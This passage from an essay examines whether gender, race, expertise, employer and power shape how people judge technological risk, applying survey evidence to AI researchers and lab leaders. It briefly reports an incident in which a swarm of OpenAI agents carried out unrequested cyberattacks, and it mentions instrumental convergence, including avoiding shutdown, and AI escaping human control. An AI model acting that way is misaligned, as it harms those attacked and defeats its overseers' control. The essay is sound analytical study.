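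A commenter on Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* also criticized how Cremer and Kemp argued, complaining that their paper covered too much at once and often asserted its claims with only a citation or two. The commenter was particularly annoyed that the paper called the advantages of developing safer technologies first "unclear" without presenting the arguments for that strategy. The complaint is partly fair, since the paper moves quickly from population ethics to volcanoes and emergency powers.

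The post was mainly about how colleagues had received the paper. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders who shared the techno-utopian approach. By December 2021 one such funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million in grants for work on potential risks from AI. Cremer did not know whether the fears were justified, and several funders replied publicly that they welcomed criticism and would not penalise it. Even if unjustified, such fears could keep people from questioning a shared estimate. Some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* later named insularity and too little independent thought among the movement's mistakes, though the experts did not agree on a common list.

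### The 2023 statement on pluralism

In May 2023, researchers from several institutions held a workshop on different approaches to existential risk. Eighteen people then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, whose principal author was Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford. The signatories included Anders Sandberg, who had written about existential risk with Bostrom, and people who rejected parts of the techno-utopian approach.

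The signatories argued that evidence about existential risk is too sparse to justify relying on one set of assumptions. They wanted the field to include more disciplines, ethical viewpoints and people from outside the United States and northern Europe, and to depend less on a few funders to decide which research goes ahead. They accepted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities. Cremer and Kemp had gone further and recommended that the public help decide which risks are worth taking.

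One critic wanted the signatories to list which neglected ideas deserved attention and which did not. Another suspected that "diversity" meant recruiting more people with left-wing views, and doubted that the signatories would welcome supporters of Donald Trump. Futerman rejected the accusation of bad faith and pointed to the range of people who had signed.

The second reader identified a gap. The statement calls for more geographic, socio-economic, cultural, gender, racial and ability diversity but does not mention politics. If values affect judgments of risk more than demographics do, as Kahan argues, a field with almost no conservatives could recruit from every continent and still gain few new opinions about AI.

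## Whether expertise removes the gap: scientists, judges and AI researchers

Most people who answered the surveys of perceived risk had no special knowledge of nuclear power, pesticides or AI. AI decision makers and their staff know a lot about AI, so they could fairly object that findings about the public don't apply to them. If men and women disagree about a technology because few of them understand it, the disagreement should shrink among experts. The status and worldview explanations predict instead that it will persist, because a scientist can still have a comfortable position or belong to a group whose standing is at stake.

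### Scientists judging nuclear power

For *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997) mailed a questionnaire to randomly chosen members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, all from its biological or physical science sections. The men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than the women did, and differences in scientific training did not explain the gap.

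Differences in attitudes to nature, technology and the ethics of risk did not explain the gap either. This is some evidence against the worldview explanation, which attributes much of the gap to values. But Kahan had not yet developed his scales, and these attitudes may not capture what his scales measure.

A scientist's field also mattered. Life scientists saw more nuclear risk than physical scientists, and the effects of sex and field were additive. In simplified form:

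perceived risk = a + b × woman + c × life scientist

The variables "woman" and "life scientist" each equal 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The gap between men and women is the same size, b, in both fields, so studying physics does not narrow it. On average, male physicists see the least risk and female life scientists see the most.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, had already found a similar division between fields among 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists tended to see more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. It is hard to say which group has the relevant expertise, because physicists and engineers know more about how a reactor might fail, while biologists know more about what radiation does to the body. People who already like nuclear technology may also be more likely to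 study physics.

Knowledge is similarly divided in AI. An engineer who trains language models may know little about how a government would use them to watch its citizens, and a political scientist may know little about how the models work. If people's fields affect how much risk they see in AI, as they do in nuclear power, a company that hires only engineers may see less danger than one that also hires social scientists, even if both employ the same proportion of women.

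### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists judge for a living whether chemicals are dangerous. In the early 1990s, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic compared members of the American Society of Toxicology with the public and found large differences between the two groups. But the toxicologists also disagreed with one another, and those employed by industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

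*Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) repeated the study in Canada. The Canadian public had quite negative attitudes to chemicals and paid little attention to dose, although a substance that is poisonous in large amounts may be harmless in small ones. They also had great confidence in animal studies that found a chemical caused cancer, whereas many toxicologists doubted that such results predicted much about humans. Training therefore seems to change how people judge chemicals.

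Despite their expertise, the toxicologists' technical judgments still varied with their employer, gender and worldview. This is stronger evidence that expertise does not remove the gap than a difference in general attitudes would be, because a toxicologist's training is supposed to settle technical judgments.

The pattern was similar in Britain. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that among members of the British Toxicology Society, women had consistently stronger anti-chemical attitudes than men, and toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. When respondents read technical summaries of animal studies, they disagreed considerably about whether the chemicals were toxic.

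These surveys can't show why industry toxicologists saw less danger. A toxicologist may come to think well of chemicals because a chemical company pays her salary. She may instead have taken the job because she already thought well of them, or she may have seen safety tests that university toxicologists have not. All three explanations could also apply to someone who works at an AI company, and only the first is clearly a bias.

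In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argued more broadly that worldviews and values influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Questions such as whether AI will permanently escape human control go well beyond what anyone has been able to observe.

### Judges on and off their own subject

The evidence on judges is more encouraging. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public two problems about the meaning of a law. They varied legally irrelevant details to make the people involved more appealing to readers with one worldview or another.

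Members of the public tended to interpret the law to suit their values, but judges and lawyers with opposing worldviews gave similar answers. Law students were only modestly less biased than the public. Experience may teach lawyers to set their values aside, or students who cannot do so may be less likely to stay in law.

The judges divided by worldview on climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, as the public did. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that professional judgment protects people from identity-protective cognition only when they are making the kind of decision they trained for.

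AI researchers get quick, repeated feedback on some of their judgments. A researcher who predicts that a new training method will reduce a model's errors can test this within days, and can make and test hundreds of such predictions. Nobody gets that kind of practice at estimating the probability of human extinction. The judges' results therefore give little reason to expect skill at building models to carry over to estimating the risk of catastrophe, although the comparison is imperfect because AI researchers know far more about AI than judges know about the climate.

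The judges' agreement also doesn't mean they read the law correctly. If they had all misread it in the same way, the experiment would still have found no effect of worldview.

### What men and women in the public think of AI

Testing whether expertise narrows the gap for AI requires knowing how large the gap is among people without expertise. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 residents of the United States and Canada in November 2023 and published their results in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. The participants came from an opt-in panel of people who had volunteered to take surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*).

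Participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages are slightly below the midpoint of the scale, so both groups had mixed feelings and differed only in degree.

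The statement also combines risks with benefits. A woman might score higher than a man because she expects less good from AI, even if both fear it equally. *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, from Northeastern Global News, provides some evidence of this. It reports that women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they did not know what AI's benefits were.

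Among both men and women, those with more education saw less risk in AI, but women still saw more risk than men with the same level of education. Education therefore did not remove the gap, although a university degree does not make someone an expert in AI.

Borwein and Magistro's team suspected that the gender gap was related to dislike of uncertainty. They asked participants to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the guaranteed money shows a dislike of uncertainty. Women chose it more often than men did. Men and women who preferred the gamble saw similar risk in AI, and a clear gap appeared only among people who preferred the guaranteed payment.

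The researchers then ran an experiment in which each participant read about a company considering generative AI and was given a chance, from 30% to 100%, that adopting it would produce a net gain in jobs. At 30%, women's support for the company's plan averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's averaged 2.98. At 100%, the gap disappeared. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues also report in *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence* that women became more supportive of government intervention as the benefits became less certain.

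Because the researchers told participants the chance of job gains, this experiment measured risk acceptance more than risk perception. Some participants may not have believed the number or thought about their own jobs instead. A company can create more jobs than it cuts and still dismiss its secretaries, so women in vulnerable occupations could have stayed more cautious even when a net gain was certain. On average they did not, which suggests that uncertainty itself mattered.

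If the same is true of larger decisions about AI, male board members might be more willing than female ones to approve a risky release. This extrapolates from one employer's staffing to much greater harms.

Concern about AI also seems to be more closely tied to women's behaviour than to men's. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed two British government surveys with 9,172 respondents in total. In 2023 and 2024, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on society, such as on mental health and the environment. Stephany and Duszynski think women's restraint may be a reasonable response to real harms, and object to treating men's behaviour as the standard.

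### AI experts in the Pew survey

The best comparison of AI experts with the public is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, on subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics.

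| Answer | Men in the public | Women in the public | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 22% | 12% | 63% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 15% | 7% | 53% | 30% |
| More concerned than excited | 46% | 55% | 11% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 31% | 18% | 81% | 64% |

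The gap between men and women is larger among experts than among the public on every question. For example, male experts were 27 percentage points more likely than female experts to expect AI to be good for the country, while the gap among the public was 10 points. Such comparisons can mislead when few people in one group are optimistic, because that group has less room for a large gap.

Comparing odds reduces this problem. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not. On the first question, the odds were 0.63 ÷ 0.37 = 1.70 for male experts and 0.36 ÷ 0.64 = 0.56 for female experts, so the men's odds were about 3.0 times the women's. In the public, the men's odds were about 2.1 times the women's. The ratios for personal benefit were closer, at 2.4 among experts and 2.0 in the public. The gap was no smaller among experts on either measure.

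But the male and female experts may have had different expertise. If more of the women had spoken at conferences on ethics and more of the men at conferences on engineering, field would explain some of the gap. Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic could separate sex from field in their nuclear survey and found that both mattered, but the Pew figures do not separate them. The Pew figures also cover only the experts who chose to respond. McClain and colleagues could not weight the responses to match the profession because nobody has reliable figures for its membership.

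Scientific American suggested that scientists worry less than laypeople partly because most scientists are white men. The Pew results allow a rough test of the part about men. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country. If half of them had been women, and each sex had answered as it did, the figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Female experts were also more optimistic than men in the public (36% versus 22%). Working on AI, or choosing to, is associated with a much bigger difference in outlook than being a man is.

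#### Which harms divide the experts

The experts were less worried than the public about some risks but not others. Among experts, 25% were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 56% of the public. But 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group about bias.

Men and women who work on AI disagreed about some harms but not others. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, female experts were far more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information. They were somewhat more worried about people losing human connection (45% versus 35%), but men and women felt similarly about job loss and about AI impersonating people.

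A general tendency among women to worry more would not easily explain this pattern. Women who work on AI may feel about as secure in their jobs as their male colleagues, which would explain the agreement on job loss. They may also have more reason than men to expect that a biased system will treat them badly. In the survey, 27% of female experts thought that the people who design AI take women's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of male experts. This fits the status explanation, although the survey did not test it directly.

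When Pew asked the general public about specific harms, most differences between men and women were minimal. Expertise may therefore have sharpened some disagreements by making people more aware of problems that affect them. But the harms Pew asked about are everyday ones, and someone who worries about data misuse may still think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

#### Companies and universities

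The experts also differed by employer, much as the toxicologists had. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so company employees were not more trusting of institutions in general.

Even so, nearly four in ten experts working in the industry distrusted companies, though a conference speaker at a company may have no say over what it releases.

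Too few Black and Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report whether white experts saw less risk than others, so its results cover only the gender half of the white male effect. Far more experts said that AI designers take white adults' views into account at least somewhat well (73%) than said the same of Black adults' views (27%).

### Language researchers on catastrophe in 2022

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), does include a question about catastrophe and a comparison by minority status. Its respondents were specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. They answered in May and June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

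Among respondents who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The figure was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in the field.

The results cover 327 researchers, including 81 women and about 85 members of underrepresented minorities. With groups that small, each figure could easily be off by about 11 points, although the differences between groups were statistically significant. The 327 were only about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to represent. Well over half lived in the United States, and many had heard of the survey on Twitter.

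Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to testing for differences by race among AI researchers. It is imperfect because respondents decided for themselves whether they were an "underrepresented minority", which does not mean the same thing as "nonwhite". A white researcher from a country with few people in the field might have said yes, and an Asian-American researcher might have said no.

The demographic differences had little effect on the field's overall opinion. Based on the published shares, about 33% of the respondents who were not women thought such a catastrophe plausible. If women had made up half of the sample, the overall share would have risen from 36% to about 40%. Michael and colleagues found a correlation of .19 between minority status and answers to the question, which means that minority status accounts for less than 4% of the variation. They also noted more disagreement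 within demographic groups than between them.

Michael and colleagues suggested that women and minorities might be more pessimistic because technology has disproportionately harmed them in the past. This is more plausible given another of their results, that only 37% of the women thought a model trained on text alone could understand language in some meaningful sense, compared with 58% of the men. The women were more worried about catastrophe but less impressed by the technology. Some may have been thinking of people giving unreliable systems too much power, rather than of a highly intelligent system escaping control.

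Several respondents also thought all-out nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and would have agreed to a milder version of the question. Others objected to the question's implication that AI systems make decisions at all. Michael and colleagues warned that people may have answered such questions partly to show which camp they belonged to. Kahan would expect this of the public, and the warning suggests that researchers may do it too.

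The survey also showed that respondents who feared AI did not necessarily oppose building it. Of all respondents, 23% thought both that an AI catastrophe was plausible and that their field's future effect on the world would be good. They may have thought the catastrophe unlikely, or the benefits worth the risk. Men and women differed more on whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways, with 74% of women and 53% of men agreeing that it is.

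### Seeing a risk and using the technology anyway

A small study of students found a gap in acceptance but not in perceived risk. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in computing and data science at a private American university. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and autonomous weapons. They also read about 10 uses of AI, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, without being told the risks, and rated how risky each use was and how willing they would be to adopt it.

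Men and women did not differ significantly in either kind of risk rating. If anything, the men were slightly more concerned about the named risks. But they were also more willing to adopt the technology, averaging 3.55 out of 5 compared with 3.26 for the women, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Yu and colleagues concluded that technical education equalises how men and women see the risks. Their data can't establish this, because they did not survey the students before their courses and had only 23 respondents from other fields for comparison. Men and women who choose to study computing may already have agreed before they started. The sample was also too small to rule out that women see moderately more risk than men in the 10 uses. Only 15 of the students were white, so the study provides almost no evidence about white men.

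The results by field of study are harder to dismiss. Students of computer science and data science were more concerned about the named risks than other students, yet more willing to adopt the technology, so ignorance of the dangers doesn't explain their willingness. Yu and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes people feel in control, which is close to what Flynn and colleagues proposed about white men in 1994.

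*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* surveyed local officials in the United States about nine uses of AI, including facial recognition, prison sentencing and military force. Between 407 and 445 officials answered each question. Being white did not predict support for any of the nine uses. Gender predicted support for three, but by a standard lenient enough that about one of the nine would pass by chance. Concern about biased algorithms predicted support or opposition for all nine.

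This seems to show that values and beliefs matter more than demographics among officials. But the analysis controlled for concern about algorithmic bias, which could hide a demographic difference if female or nonwhite officials are more concerned about it. The officials were also judging whether to use AI in government, which requires much less knowledge of the technology than deciding whether to build a more powerful system.

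### Asking experts for extinction estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey to ask experts for a probability of extinction, which none of the surveys above did. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was 5%, so half of the respondents gave that figure or a higher one.

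That median combines answers from men and women in many countries, so it cannot show whether white men gave lower estimates than other researchers. It does show that a typical respondent took the danger of extinction seriously. But a group of mostly male experts can do that and still give lower estimates than a more mixed group would have.

The answers also depended on the wording. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was 10% for the second question and 5% for the first.

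Changing a few words in the question doubled the median estimate, perhaps because describing a particular way for things to go wrong made disaster easier to imagine. Comparing the extinction estimates of men and women, or of lab leaders and other researchers, therefore requires asking both groups exactly the same question. Even then, a gap of a few percentage points would be no larger than the effect of the wording.

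Critics also object that asking about extinction puts the idea into people's heads. Researchers at University College London avoided this in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by asking open questions, which let people describe AI's dangers in their own words. But the answers show which dangers people think to mention, rather than how likely they think each one is. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might still mention misinformation first, because it is already happening.

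The survey by Grace and colleagues could also be skewed by who replied, since only about 15% of the researchers they contacted took part. Suppose that 30% of all AI researchers were seriously worried about extinction, and that a quarter of the worried ones replied but only about 11% of the others did. The overall response rate would be about 15%, and half of the respondents would be worried. The survey would then overstate the share of worried researchers by 20 percentage points. If worried researchers were less likely to reply than others, it would understate that share.

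Survey organisers can check whether the people who replied resemble those who did not in country, sex or number of citations. They cannot directly check whether the two groups hold the same views, which matters most here. The choice of whom to survey can also change the results greatly. The median at the February 2026 existential-risk summit was 25%, five times the median among the conference authors, although the summit question covered only the years before 2100.

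### Why AI experts disagree

Demographics may explain only a little of the disagreement among AI experts. Severin Field (2025) looked for other explanations in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts tended to fall into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control.

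Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many did not know the main arguments for those risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

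Field's results suggest that an AI expert is not necessarily an expert on AI risk. Someone can spend a career making image recognition more accurate without ever reading an argument about loss of control. This would mean that some technical people see little danger because they haven't studied the risks, rather than because of their race or sex.

Worry may also lead to familiarity. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about how it might go wrong, and so to learn the vocabulary, than people who find the idea absurd. Cremer and Kemp could add that these concepts come largely from a community with unusual views about the future, so a researcher who learns them may absorb some of that community's assumptions. An experiment could separate these explanations by having randomly chosen researchers study the strongest arguments on both sides, then comparing their estimates with those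 of researchers who had not.

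## Whether the findings describe the people who run AI labs

No published study appears to have surveyed the leaders of AI companies using Flynn and colleagues' hazard ratings or Kahan's worldview scales. Just Capital surveyed 103 executives about AI in January 2026 for its *Wave 2 AI Report* (2026), but they came from corporations in general. Field sorted 111 AI experts into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, but these categories don't show who had a say over releasing a model. Any claim about how lab leaders perceive risk therefore depends on indirect evidence.

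### Who leads the labs

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, are both white American men. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chair, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who grew up in India. American surveys offer little guidance on how Kavukcuoglu or Pichai sees risk.

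Women hold some senior posts at AI labs. Daniela Amodei, for example, co-founded Anthropic and is its president. OpenAI hired four prominent women as executives, but only one, the finance chief Sarah Friar, still had her original job in August 2026, as Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*. Two of the others had left their posts for health reasons.

The best count of boards, reported by Hinchliffe (2025) in *More than 40% of AI startups in California*, covers 140 of the best-funded private AI companies based in California. Women held 15% of the board seats, and more than 40% of the boards had no women. Among companies that had raised over $100 million, women held 19% of the seats. No comparable count by race seems to exist.

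These figures show that men dominate the boards, but the survey averages imply that this has only a small effect on perceived risk. If women see more risk than men by 0.3 standard deviations, raising women's share of a board from 15% to 50% would raise the board's average perceived risk by 0.35 × 0.3, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. This calculation treats directors as typical men and women, which they are not, so their values and position may matter more than their gender.

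### Technology founders and the worldview scales

Kahan's explanation applies most strongly to white men who are hierarchical individualists. The closest evidence on whether lab leaders fit that description is a February 2017 survey of technology founders, reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018). The survey went to 4,245 founders and chief executives, and 691 replied. The analysis covered the American citizens and residents among them, most of whom were millionaires.

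About 75% of these founders had supported Hillary Clinton for president in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Most (82%) favoured universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also thought the law made it too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence. When Broockman and colleagues asked people to choose the statement closest to their own view, the founders stood out from other wealthy and politically active Americans:

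| Preferred policy | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, but do not regulate business tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Do both | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |
| Regulate business tightly, but do not tax the wealthy for social programmes | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |

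The founders do not look like hierarchical individualists. They scored very low on racial resentment and on authoritarianism, which the researchers measured by asking whether children should learn traits such as obedience or self-reliance. Kahan's hierarchy scale includes items on equal rights and the distribution of wealth, so the founders would probably score as egalitarians. Their dislike of regulation would make them score as more individualist, though only 23.5% agreed that government should only provide defence and police.

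Of Kahan's four groups, the founders are therefore closest to the egalitarian individualists. White men in that group were more concerned about the environment than white men overall, which suggests that founders worry about pollution more than most white men do. AI may be different, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualists and egalitarians were both more supportive of it. Holding both sets of values might make founders unusually enthusiastic about AI.

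Founders' opposition to regulation also seems to go beyond self-interest. Broockman and colleagues asked some respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's increase was fair and 96% thought the florists' was, while most of the public thought the florists' increase was unfair. Computer science students at Stanford, who mostly had no company to protect yet, were also less favourable to regulation than biology students there. A founder with these views might oppose a safety law while accepting that the danger is real.

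The survey is almost ten years old, and some technology leaders have since changed their politics. The Washington Post, quoted by FlowingData (2025), reported that many of the richest had backed Republicans in 2024, when the party was promising to limit AI regulation. Altman called himself politically homeless in 2025, according to Fortune. Fortune also reported in April 2025 that many ordinary technology workers had remained liberal. The leaders' values may have changed less than their party allegiances, since founders already disliked regulation in 2017.

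Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied the tweets of a much richer group. They started with the 100 richest people in technology in 2017, 94 of whom were men, and found 30 with verified English-language Twitter accounts. They compared 49,790 of these users' tweets with the same number from ordinary American users. The rich users included words related to merit in 4,633 tweets and the ordinary users in 2,267. The rich users also wrote less negatively about the future. The researchers concluded that the technology elite share a meritocratic view of the world.

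A belief in merit fits individualism better than hierarchy, because it implies that people should earn their rank. But the list of merit words included "great", "value" and "plus", which are common in advertising, so a billionaire's tweet about a great new product would have counted as discussing merit. Cheerful tweets about the future are also weak evidence that billionaires see little risk, since customers and investors read them.

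### Leaders who warn about AI and keep building it

Lab leaders often describe the danger as large. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Both figures are well above the 5% median in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, although Amodei's phrase could include disasters short of extinction.

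Amodei's warnings became more urgent in 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic continues to build AI. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people train, test and govern the systems, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, which treats the risk as fixed. He considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI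 safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

A person can consistently think that the overall risk is 25% and that careful development would make it very small. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 2% if the industry makes the right choices and 40% if it doesn't, and that there is a 40% chance of the right choices. The overall risk is:

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40% = 24.8%

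For someone with these beliefs, the decision to build depends heavily on whether their own company makes the right choices more likely. Amodei believes that Anthropic does, because its safety practices put pressure on rivals to adopt them. Flynn and colleagues suggested that people who control a technology see less danger in it, and his confidence in Anthropic might be an example. But developers have a good deal of control over how they train and test a model, so his confidence may be justified.

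Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, without arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

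#### Motives behind public statements

Lab leaders have reasons to exaggerate AI's dangers as well as to play them down. A warning can make a product sound powerful or support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation to its advantage. He also writes that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, so a reputation for caution has commercial value.

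Investors give AI companies reasons both to understate and to overstate risk. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A company with new shareholders may want to reassure them, but it may also want its warnings on record in case something goes wrong. Without knowing which motive is stronger, nobody can tell whether a leader's private estimate of the risk is higher or lower than the public one.

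Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main reasons were to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

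Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both judgments could be right, because Anthropic can lose much of its lead while its rivals continue at full speed. The delay is reasonable evidence that the company's leaders perceive a serious risk, though their plan to resume in January shows that they are prepared to accept some of it.

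#### Employees who see more danger

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits before safety.

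The companies denied ignoring the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even when that was costly, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

If these employees are right about their bosses, demographics are unlikely to be the main reason, because technical staff and executives at AI companies often have similar backgrounds. But worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter. An OpenAI employee who commented on the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* guessed that the vast majority of the company's staff did not take extinction risk from AI seriously. So the leaders of some companies may be more worried than most of their staff.

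### Does power make people optimistic?

Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky tested part of the status explanation in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), which reported five studies. People who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, and making participants feel powerful also made them more optimistic. Psychologists usually induce this feeling by asking people to recall a time when they had power over somebody. In other studies, people who felt powerful took more risks, seemingly because they were more optimistic about the dangers.

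Unlike in the national surveys, researchers in these experiments chose at random who would feel powerful, so the participants' earlier wealth or politics cannot explain the result. But remembering an episode of power for a few minutes is very different from running a company for years.

Later results are mixed. Jon Maner and colleagues reported in 2007 that power could make people more cautious if they strongly desired it. In 2011, Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Galinsky found that people with insecure power took more risks than people with stable power. An AI executive may want power badly and hold it insecurely, since a rival could overtake the company within months. The two studies give little basis for predicting how such a person would behave.

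A 2010 study of 42 people found that holding an expansive pose made them more willing to gamble. In the best-known failed replication in this area, Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015. The poses made participants report feeling more powerful but did not make them take more risks. This is evidence that feeling powerful does not reliably lead to risk-taking, though it does not refute Anderson and Galinsky, who used other methods.

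### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

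Judging roughly by the shuttle's later record, the engineers' estimates were much closer to the truth. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the chance of loss on each flight had been 1 in 100, the probability of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Most of the managers and engineers were white men with technical training, so race, sex and education cannot explain the thousandfold difference between their estimates of the shuttle's risk. Power might explain it, but Feynman offered two other possibilities. The managers may have knowingly exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely underestimated the risk because they communicated so poorly with the engineers.

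The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected to the warning. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then supported the launch, though he had no new technical facts. This fits Steve Rayner's view that people adopt the outlook of the role they occupy.

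The sociologist Diane Vaughan questioned this simple division in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that both engineers and managers had gradually come to treat damage to the seals as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely despite it. Using the case as evidence also raises a selection problem. People remember the Thiokol engineers because their warning came true, but few investigators study a launch that succeeded after managers overruled a worried engineer.

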